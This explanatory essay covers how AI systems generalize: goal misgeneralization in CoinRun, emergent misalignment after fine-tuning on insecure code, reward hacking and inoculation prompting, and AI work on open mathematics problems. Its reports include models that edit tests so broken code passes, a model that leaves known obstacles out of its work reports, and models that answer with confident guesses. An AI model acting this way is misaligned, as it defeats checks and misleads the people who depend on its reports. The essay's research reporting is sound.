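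Marcus wants AI to combine neural networks with symbolic systems, which apply explicit rules to any input. A calculator multiplies two large numbers correctly even if nobody has ever multiplied them before. His other example is a driverless car that meets an overturned trailer. The car needs the rule "don't run into big things", whether or not it has seen a trailer in that position. He concludes that general AI can't be close while the outlier problem has no general solution.

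The 15 puzzle model fits Marcus's description well, but the newer results with larger systems are harder to reconcile with it. Models from 2025 got most of the mARC-QA questions right, and GPT-6 Astra did well on the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games. Marcus could reply that these problems were closer to the models' training than they look, or that some of the progress supports his proposal. A model that writes a program to solve a puzzle is using a symbolic system, even if it used a neural network to learn how to write programs.

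People also fail on problems that a simple rule would solve. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, acknowledges that many people make mistakes on the eight-disc Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs. It argues that general AI should combine human adaptability with the reliability of computers, and so shouldn't be excused for making human errors. That standard is sensible for a tool people depend on, but less useful for deciding whether a system can generalize, because it would imply that most people can't generalize either.

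Nobody can say exactly what counts as an outlier for a frontier model. Bhatia knew all the training data and could calculate how rare an easy board was. The companies behind frontier models rarely disclose their data in enough detail for outsiders to do the same. Even with the full data, the answer would depend on how we measured similarity. A question about a patient on blood thinners who has no brain is probably new as a whole case, but the training data covers both blood thinners and babies born without most of their brain, so the question is close to the data if we compare individual facts.

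Without an agreed measure of distance from the training data, people can label a problem familiar or an outlier according to whether the model solved it, which would make Marcus's claim impossible to refute. A developer with access to the training data could test the claim properly by choosing a measure, predicting which new questions the model would miss, and only then running the model.

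## CoinRun: skills that carry over with the wrong goal

CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to collect a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an AI agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had kept its skill but used it for the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. Models that fail altered exam questions, by contrast, seem to lose some of their skill when the problem changes.

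Language models can also carry over too much from training. Some models trained on one narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, behave badly in conversations that have nothing to do with code.

### Running past the coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game CoinRun to test whether agents can handle levels they haven't seen. Software generates the levels, so there are plenty of new ones. The character starts at the far left of each level, and the coin is at the far right. A level ends when the character hits an obstacle, collects the coin or runs out of time, and only the coin earns a reward.

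Langosco and colleagues trained their agent on 100,000 levels and then tested it on levels with the coin placed at a random reachable spot. The agent generally ignored the coin. Its success rate can overstate how often it pursued the coin, because an agent that runs to the right will often touch the coin by accident.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (*CoinRun*, 2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected 59.1% of them, compared with 55.5% for a crude program that only ran and jumped to the right at random. They think the trained agent did slightly better because it was less likely to die or get stuck. They also watched it jump up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

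A better comparison uses the same agent with an invisible coin. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) made this comparison in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that their agent earned almost the same reward whether or not it could see the coin. In a similar check by Langosco and colleagues, the agent missed fewer coins than it would have if it had ignored them completely, so the coin may have influenced it somewhat.

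The agent did much better when Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, and better still when they did so more often. Shah and colleagues placed the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each training level, and their agent learned to collect coins throughout the level.

Langosco and colleagues found similar errors in other games. In one, an agent got a reward for opening chests, and each chest required a key. It trained in levels where keys were scarce, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

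### Why the reward didn't favour the coin

In the original training levels, getting the coin and reaching the end were the same event. If the researchers had rewarded the agent for reaching the end instead of getting the coin, every run would have earned the same reward at the same moment. With the same starting weights and random choices, training would have produced exactly the same agent. More practice on those levels could therefore never show the agent which of the two goals its designers had in mind.

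The goal the agent learns in such a case depends on the biases of the network and the training method. Langosco and colleagues expect the agent to learn a substitute for the intended goal when the substitute is simpler or offers more frequent guidance. Moving right is useful at almost every step of a CoinRun level, while recognising the coin matters only at the end.

Moving some coins gives the agent a reason to prefer the right goal, but the reason may be weak. Suppose the coin is worth 10 points and a share $\alpha$ of levels have a moved coin, which an agent that runs to the end always misses. Its average reward is then

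$$10(1-\alpha)$$

If $\alpha$ is 2%, the agent averages 9.8 points out of 10. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved that training can settle on the wrong goal if levels that distinguish it from the intended goal are rare enough. With rewards scaled from 0 to 1, this can happen whenever $\alpha$ is no larger than the shortfall training tolerates from the best possible reward.

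The theorem only establishes what is possible. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels made a large difference. In a maze game, where an agent had learned to find cheese in the upper right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to vary the cheese's position over quite a large area before the agent stopped relying on its location.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose looking for the revealing levels on purpose. They measure an agent's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible result on a level:

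$$\text{regret}(\pi,\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi',\theta)-V(\pi,\theta)$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's way of playing, $\theta$ is the level, and $V$ is the average reward. Suppose a mouse always runs to the corner of a maze, and in 1% of mazes the cheese, worth 1 point, is somewhere else. The mouse loses only 0.01 points on average, but its regret in those mazes is 1. A second program that picks the mazes with the highest regret will keep choosing them until the mouse learns to look for cheese.

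With ideal training, this method provably avoids goal misgeneralization on any mix of the available levels. In experiments, existing versions did better than ordinary training but still failed sometimes. The method also requires software that can generate the revealing levels and a reward that is correct on them. Both are easy to provide in a maze but hard to provide outside a simulation, where designers may not realise that something in the training data never varied. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant trained before the Covid pandemic, when its user always met friends in restaurants. It might keep booking restaurants when she wants video calls.

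### Goal misgeneralization and lost skill

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as occurring when any learning system, in a new situation, could do the intended task but instead behaves in a way that fits some other goal. A system counts as able to do the task if it would need only a better prompt or a little further training, compared with learning the task from scratch. The definition doesn't require the system to have a desire or any internal representation of a goal.

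An agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know shows how pursuing the wrong goal differs from losing a skill. In training, it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a loss of skill. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a bad order, it still got around the obstacles as well as before, but it followed the partner and was penalised repeatedly. It could observe the penalties and was free to stop following, yet it continued and did far worse than an agent that moved at random.

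A more skilful follower would have done even worse, because it would have reached more wrong spheres. This is the main reason more capability may not help. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves this more generally. If two goals have the same optimal behaviour throughout training but very different optimal behaviour elsewhere, there is an agent that understands its environment correctly, acts capably everywhere and still pursues the wrong goal. The proof doesn't show that training is likely to produce such an agent.

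Greater capability may sometimes help. A system that understands language can be told to "collect the coin", which removes an ambiguity that the CoinRun agent had no way to resolve. But instructions don't always work. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, ten examples of arithmetic problems with two unknowns, in which the computer asked for each unknown before answering. The prompt also said to give the answer once all the values were known. When asked to evaluate 6 + 2, Gopher replied "What's 6?" Gopher was an early language model, so its mistake is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

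Continued learning can correct a wrong goal, but sometimes too late. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent earned points by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. While the agent was still unskilled, chopping faster always helped. Once it became good at chopping, it cut down nearly every tree and earned almost nothing for a long time, until it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers changed the game so that trees stopped growing back once all were gone, the agent never recovered.

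### How to tell them apart

Rose Hadshar objects in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) that goal misgeneralization and lost skill are often hard to distinguish. She gives the example of a program that learned to recognise malignant skin tumours partly by the rulers doctors had placed next to them. We could say that it competently pursues the goal of finding rulers, or that it is bad at finding tumours. She adds that researchers had observed only behaviour, so they couldn't know what goal a system had learned, if any. All the examples she found came from demonstrations, and none had caused real harm.

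In CoinRun, the two explanations predict different results, provided that researchers record more than the number of coins.

| What the agent does | Coin at the end | Coin elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Pursues the coin | Collects it | Collects it |
| Runs to the end | Collects it | Reaches the end, collects the coin only by accident |
| Loses its skill when the coin moves | Collects it | Dies or gets stuck, often without reaching either |

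Langosco and colleagues' agent fits the second row. To test whether it was heading for the wall at the end or simply moving right, they made the wall permeable. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall. Two parts of the same system had learned different substitutes for the coin, so saying that the agent had one goal is a simplification.

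The definition by Shah and colleagues suggests another test for the tumour program, which is to train it briefly on pictures without rulers. If it soon became good at finding tumours, it already had most of the skill, but if it needed nearly as much training as a new program, it had never learned to recognise them. The boundary between these two cases is still vague, because nobody has specified how little training counts as brief.

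Armstrong and colleagues ran a similar test in CoinRun. Their software used the new levels, without any reward, to generate two possible goals, and a person could identify the right one by choosing between two pictures. After another 100,000 training steps, compared with 200 million originally, the agent collected 71.7% of the moved coins. This suggests that the agent already had much of the necessary skill. But the method is proprietary, and the company that owns it ran the test.

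Hadshar's point about internal goals remains, but behaviour can at least show whether an agent's choices are consistent. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes, then gave them mazes with two objects, usually in combinations they hadn't met. The researchers gave each object a score and predicted the agent's choices with

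$$P(\text{A over B})=\sigma(\text{score}_A-\text{score}_B)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. If A scores 3, B scores 2 and C scores 0, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time and A over C 95% of the time. An agent that chose erratically, or preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, wouldn't fit such scores. For pairs that the researchers had left out when calculating the scores, this method correctly predicted the more popular object 89.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

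The agents' preferences also depended on their training history. If an agent first learned to find one object and then another, it often still favoured features of the first. Brown and Young built a simple model that predicts preferences from the sequence of training goals. Designers could eventually use such a model to predict a wrong goal before they test for it. For now, the results don't transfer well even between mazes. Shape usually mattered more than colour to these agents, but an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to find a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line 89% of the time.

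### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that a language model can learn a much broader lesson than its training examples contain. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming requests that the assistant always answered with insecure code, which the users hadn't asked for and weren't warned about. Afterward, the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice when people asked about other subjects. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means acting against the developers' intentions.

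The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives rates of about 20% for GPT-4o and 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. It also reports that the effect grows with model size, another sign that capability alone doesn't keep a model from learning the wrong lesson.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two controls that helped identify the cause. Models trained on secure code didn't become misaligned, and neither did models trained on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. Programming practice therefore doesn't explain the effect, and apparently neither does insecure code alone. The important factor seemed to be that the assistant had harmed its users without telling them.

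As in CoinRun, the training examples fit more than one lesson. They could come from an assistant that writes insecure code only when someone asks for a program, or from one that is generally malicious. One proposed explanation is that fine-tuning shifts the model towards the malicious character, or persona, because the model learned in earlier training how such characters behave.

Evidence from inside the models partly supports this. In an experiment described in the survey, researchers calculated the average difference in internal activity between misaligned and ordinary versions of a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion weights. Adding this difference to the ordinary model's activity caused up to 50% of its answers to be misaligned, and removing it from the misaligned model's activity eliminated the misalignment.

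However, correcting one related trait doesn't correct everything. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Using a similar technique to push the model towards honesty then raised its score on an honesty test from 46.2% to as much as 79.4%, above the 56.3% it had scored before the fine-tuning. But 20.8% or 24.2% of its answers were still misaligned, depending on the variant.

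### Remedies that depend on the question

An obvious remedy is to add good examples to the bad ones. Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and asked GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 questions such as "How do I make a quick buck?" They then repeated the questions with an instruction to write the answer as a piece of text in Python, which made the request look a little like the bad training examples.

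| Questions | Insecure code in the training mix | GPT-4o misaligned | GPT-4.1 misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Up to 90% | Below 0.4% | Below 2.1% |
| With the Python format | 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| With the Python format | 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

The remedy seemed to work almost perfectly on ordinary questions. But with the Python format, cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% hardly helped GPT-4o, and models trained on only 5% insecure code still showed some misalignment. Models trained first on the insecure code and then on up to 10,000 good conversations also behaved well until a question looked like code.

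The moved coins in CoinRun suggest why, since they helped by showing the agent cases where the two goals required different actions. Good conversations that don't look like code fit both the rule "always be helpful" and the rule "be helpful unless the request looks like code". To rule out the second, a developer would need good answers to requests that do look like code. This is only an inference from the two experiments, and adding such answers would be harder when nobody knows which training examples are bad.

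The misbehaviour also spread beyond the kind of task in the bad examples. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless and without fish. None of the model's answers were misaligned when someone was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the person was bored on a fishing trip. The model had learned to misbehave when fish came up, even outside recipes.

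These results also weaken one of the original controls. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained on the "educational" insecure code gave misaligned answers if the question mentioned an educational purpose. Betley and colleagues missed this because their questions contained no such cue. The models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not hold for newer ones.

### From reward hacking to wider misbehaviour

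Insecure code was an artificial choice of training data, but developers can teach models similar lessons by accident. In reward hacking, a model earns its reward by exploiting a fault in the way its work is checked. For example, a model asked to repair a program might change the tests so that the broken program passes. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes goal misgeneralization from problems like this, in which the system is given an imperfect stand-in for the intended goal. In CoinRun the reward was correct and the agent scored poorly on the changed levels, whereas a reward hacker scores well because the reward is faulty.

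In a 2025 study, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that reward hacking under more realistic training conditions could also lead to emergent misalignment. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the Anthropic team then trained a model further on human feedback and found that it was still misaligned in some contexts. Similarly, in the insecure code case, later training on good examples corrected the model's behaviour mainly in situations like those examples.

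Anthropic has also used a remedy called inoculation prompting in training its own models. The developer says in the training prompts that the bad behaviour is acceptable, for example that reward hacking is allowed on this task. A model that exploits a faulty test is then doing something permitted, so the example is no longer evidence that the assistant is dishonest.

Dubiński and colleagues tested the idea on three sets of bad examples. It prevented misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but the added statement itself came to trigger them. Harmless instructions with a similar form also triggered them, even some with the opposite meaning. The remaining misalignment was usually lower when the model trained on answers it had written itself, or when the examples included reasoning, but it didn't disappear.

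Anthropic's training probably has both of these features, so its models may be less affected than most of those in the experiments. Dubiński and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples, whereas Anthropic used inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning. The experiments therefore don't measure how much misalignment remains in Anthropic's models. Still, they show that a developer who uses this remedy should also test the model with prompts that resemble the training prompts, because tests with ordinary questions can miss the problem.

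## Open research problems: work whose answer nobody knows yet

Open research problems have no known solution, so there is no answer key to check an answer against. In mathematics, a computer can still check a complete proof. In most other research, people have to judge whether an experiment was worth running and whether its results mean what the researcher claims. AI systems had their most striking successes of 2026 in mathematics. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859, and independent programs confirmed the proof within a day. A month earlier, six AI models had tried the everyday work of the research institute Epoch AI, and none could reliably do it to the institute's standard.

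### What a proof checker checks

Mathematicians usually write proofs in prose and leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in. But in Lean, a programming language for proofs, every step has to follow from a definition, an earlier result or one of a few basic assumptions called axioms. To show that the sum of two even numbers is even, a mathematician might just write 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). Lean also needs the rule that allows the 2 to be taken outside the brackets, which is available in Mathlib, a shared library of results already proved in Lean. If someone writes 2m − 2n = 2(m + n) by mistake, Lean rejects it because no rule permits the step.

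A small program called the kernel does the final check, so a reader doesn't have to trust the person or AI model that found the proof. The disadvantage is the extra work. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a geometry problem that an OpenAI model resolved in an 18-page paper. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the paper cited a deep theorem that wasn't in Mathlib and had to be proved from scratch.

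Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone leaves out "greater than 2", the statement is false, because 2 isn't the sum of two primes. An AI model could disprove it in a few lines and Lean would correctly accept the disproof, but Goldbach's conjecture would still be open. Contradictory conditions cause the opposite problem. Any claim about "every even prime greater than 2" is easy to prove, because there are no such numbers. A model that earns rewards for accepted proofs could learn to exploit mistakes like these, which would be a form of reward hacking.

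Lean also can't check whether a result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found existing papers that solved them. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, had marked them as open only because he didn't know of a solution. If the proofs in those papers were correct, even a perfect checker would have accepted them.

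### Sixty-eight problems chosen in advance

Companies have announced many AI solutions to open problems, but they rarely disclose how many problems they tried. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) was designed to measure AI's success on such problems more systematically. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), he looked for the most difficult and interesting ones, and required that a solution to any of them be worth a paper in a high-level journal.

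One of them is to find the fewest colours needed to paint an infinite plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians have narrowed the answer to 5, 6 or 7, and the test includes a separate conjecture for each. Another problem is split into two conjectures, so the 68 conjectures cover 65 of the problems on Bloom's website.

Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with $300 of computation and 72 hours. It had no internet access, but it could search 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022, run calculations and test its work in Lean. To score, it had to submit a complete Lean proof or disproof. A separate program checked that the submission proved exactly the statement Epoch had set and used only the permitted axioms. Fifty of the formal statements came from a public library maintained by Google DeepMind. Epoch used AI to write the other 18, and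 Bloom checked that they matched the original problems.

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. It disproved one conjecture with a counterexample after 15 hours and proved another after 16. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Epoch also gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. These don't count toward its score, but Astra solved three more problems.

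| Problem number on Bloom's site | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved the first two problems every time, always for less than $300, so a repeat of the official run would probably have produced a similar score. Each solution to the other three cost more than the official budget. Epoch made another 172 attempts on the remaining problems, all of which failed. Together, the attempts cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem, because nearly all the money went to failed attempts.

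The 3% result depends on more than mathematical insight, since a model that found a correct argument but ran out of money while translating it into Lean scored nothing. It is also specific to one model, one set-up and one budget. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions from various sources, many of them from the more than 700 manuscripts OpenAI released earlier that month.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

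On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 "families" of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results the company considered significant enough. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is central to understanding how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain computing problems.

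About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Readers had to rely on prose proofs for the rest. OpenAI had faced this difficulty in February, when it tried a model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. Scientific American reported that experts soon questioned several First Proof submissions that had at first looked credible.

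Problems with the October release emerged within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. It also revised 14 others, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to an updated citation, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. Lean is designed to catch this kind of error, because the faulty step wouldn't follow from the one before.

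Reports disagree about who found the mistake. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI credits an internal audit. Infobae reports that some of the corrected papers also had faults that invalidated their conclusions.

The 17 manuscripts withdrawn or revised in the first day make up 2.4% of the total, but they include only the faults people found quickly, so the true error rate could be much higher. Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician, expects most of the proofs to be correct or repairable but thinks that some contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the manuscripts without a Lean proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell University said that OpenAI should have released the Lean-checked manuscripts first.

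Checking the others by hand is slow. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He found seven of them relevant, and only one had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a mathematician who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that he would have thrown it in the bin as a journal editor. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, however, thought the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work, and Michael Douglas of Harvard said the release began a new era for mathematics.

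Even if every manuscript were correct, the release wouldn't show how often the model solves a new problem. If each family answered one of the roughly 4,000 problems, the success rate would be about 9%. But OpenAI left out results it considered less significant, and some mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of the questions itself. Sutherland wants the company to publish the problems the model failed to solve. That list would show mathematicians which kinds of problem it can't solve, which would help them more than another hundred successes.

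### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every point where the zeta function equals zero lies on one vertical line, where the "real part" is exactly 1/2. The zeta function is closely connected to how prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians have proved many theorems that assume the hypothesis is true.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had developed with an internal version of Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with a four-page note instead of a paper. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Mathlib Initiative and the organisation that develops Lean certified the next day that the statement and the proof were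 correct.

Nobody could have read 17 million lines in a day, so the reviewers checked the proof with several programs. These were written independently, so a bug in one was unlikely to let a false proof through. Two of them come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect argument. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), one program took a little over three minutes and another about 28 minutes. Alpöge and Claude had worked on the proof for about six weeks, so this is an extreme case of an answer taking longer to generate than to verify.

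The reviewers also had to rule out the Goldbach kind of mistake. Mathlib has its own formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. One reviewer found that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, so it didn't assume the hypothesis. He also used the proof to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, which would probably have failed if the formal version had accidentally covered only some of the zeros. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

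The proof also confirms one of OpenAI's October claims, that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. This must be true if all the nontrivial zeros have a real part of 1/2, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's argument for the claim was valid.

Alpöge says his work also proves the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions. The joint certificate covers only the classical version, although HeadTopics reports that one of the checks included statements related to the generalized version.

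International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the Oxford mathematician James Maynard as saying that no human fully understood the proof by early December. Alpöge himself admits he hasn't mastered some of the mathematics in it. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, hadn't decided whether to pay. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

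Some of this caution is about how to apply old prize rules to AI, but understanding the proof also has practical value. Mathematicians can use the theorem immediately, but they can't easily apply its methods to other problems until someone explains them.

### Research that software can't mark

Most research has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. Software can test whether a program runs or whether a calculation is right, but it can't decide whether an experiment answers the question that prompted it. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues reported that AI agents had done the engineering on unpublished questions in AI research, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results.

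Epoch AI found a similar pattern when it tested whether models could do its own staff's work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The 11 tasks included designing graphics, writing short research reports, building interactive data tools and designing research. Six models each got one attempt per task, without human help. They had a workspace and about as much background information as a new employee would have.

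Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were roughly tied for first place, but no model could reliably meet Epoch's standards. The best models were good at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, but worse at designing informative experiments and interpreting results. Suppose a researcher asks one model to test whether another has learned a game or memorised it. The first model might write flawless software for playing the game a thousand times, but if it uses only the public levels, no error message will appear and the results won't show whether the other model learned the game.

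The test was small, and Epoch's staff both chose the tasks and set the standard. The models also had only one unaided attempt, whereas a new employee could ask questions and correct a first draft, so the test may underestimate how useful the models are to someone who works with them. It is a fair test of whether they can replace that person, and Epoch concluded that they cannot yet.

GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that it rated "High" for AI self-improvement. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework defined High as having the same effect as giving each of its researchers a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. That would speed up research a lot, but the researchers would still be in charge of it.

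The tests behind the rating also concern engineering more than judgement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's descriptions of them on his blog, thezvi. In one, the model has to find out why an experiment at OpenAI failed. In another, it has to write a program that performs a calculation faster on an OpenAI chip while producing the same output. The rest involve training a small language model in less time, improving an existing one within a fixed budget, and building systems that predict accurately on data they haven't seen. Someone else has chosen the goal in each test, and software can measure success in most. Mowshowitz thinks the tests are too few to give a great picture by themselves, but good enough in combination with OpenAI's experience of using the model.

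A high score on these tests is therefore consistent with Epoch's results, because a model can be an excellent research engineer and still be unable to decide which experiment to run. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. Lean's checker would reject a proof with a gap left by such an omission, but a reader of an ordinary research report might never learn that, for example, half the data was missing.

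### Why models guess

A researcher who can't solve a problem can say so, which is often the most useful thing to report. Language models frequently give a confident wrong answer instead. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) attributes this to how developers train and score the models.

Part of the problem begins when a model learns from text. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to spell well, but no pattern reveals a stranger's birthday. If the training text mentions the date only once or not at all, the model can produce a plausible date but has little basis for choosing the right one. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues think this hasn't worked well because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

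Suppose a model has a probability $p$ of being right, and a wrong answer costs $c$ points. If it answers, its expected score is

$$p-(1-p)c$$

A model that abstains scores 0. When wrong answers carry no penalty, $c$ is 0 and the expected score from guessing is $p$, the chance of being right. Even a guess with a 1% chance of success is then better than abstaining, so training a model to do well on such tests trains it to guess.

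Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and abstaining scores 0. A model with 60% confidence in its answer should abstain, because answering has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. At 80% confidence, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer. The break-even point is 75%. Kalai and colleagues propose that the main tests used to compare models include a penalty like this in their instructions, to make clear how much confidence an answer requires.

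A verifier reduces the harm done by a wrong guess. When Astra failed at Epoch's Erdős problems, Epoch lost money, but no mathematician had to read a false proof. Guessing is sensible when software discards the failures. If a model sends a specialist ten unchecked proofs, each with a 60% chance of being right, about four will be wrong, and she may need days to find the mistake in each. OpenAI created roughly this situation when it released hundreds of results without Lean proofs, although it warned that some might contain errors.

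Penalties help only if the model's confidence is accurate, and the medical models that Kim and colleagues tested were overconfident. Someone also has to know the right answer to apply the penalty. Developers can do this with solved problems, but they have to hope the model's caution transfers to open ones, where nobody can score it until someone finds the answer.

### Do the proofs only recombine known methods?

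Jeremy Howard, who helped develop an early language model in 2018, argued in a March 2026 interview that such models don't do well outside their training distribution. They can combine what they have learned in so many ways that they seem creative, he said, but they fail when his research takes them beyond it. His example was a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a computer, which Claude had written in the programming language Rust. According to Howard, Claude's compiler copied a design choice found in only one other compiler, a well-known one whose creator now regards the choice as a mistake.

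Howard thought the Erdős solutions were similar, and that the models had combined closely related ideas that people had already worked out. He said he knew much less about mathematics than about programming and was passing on what mathematicians had told him. He was also speaking months before the results of August to November.

Some of the later evidence supports him. In August, OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and computer science. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that OpenAI staff helped prepare the manuscripts and formalize the proofs, but that AI generated the mathematical arguments. One result concerned soficity, a question about approximating infinite groups with finite ones. The mathematician Fournier-Facio told Scientific American that OpenAI's announcement ignored two recent papers by people that had already made important progress on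 it. He said that OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to credit those ideas properly in the paper itself.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also relied on existing techniques. Alpöge says that he steered the work toward a promising approach, and that the breakthrough came when he and Claude combined several known methods. According to International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), Claude suggested how long to make the argument's chain of "theta lifts", which carry information from one kind of mathematical object to another.

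If this counts as recombination, then recombination is enough to solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 160 years. Howard may be right about how the models work, but we can no longer infer much from his description about what they can't do. People also build proofs from earlier ideas. In February, the mathematician Daniel Litt said of the First Proof submissions that "nothing in math is totally without precedent," explaining why originality is harder to judge than correctness.

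The stronger part of Howard's claim is that the ideas were already closely related. This seems at least partly true for the soficity result. It is harder to believe about the Riemann hypothesis, because generations of experts knew many of the relevant methods and didn't find a combination that worked. But Alpöge's guidance may have supplied the hardest step to find, and we have only his account of who contributed what. Nobody can properly judge how original the argument is until someone understands it.

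Astra's five solutions to Erdős problems are cleaner evidence in one respect, because Astra found them without a mathematician guiding it. When Epoch announced them, mathematicians hadn't yet had time to assess how new the ideas were.

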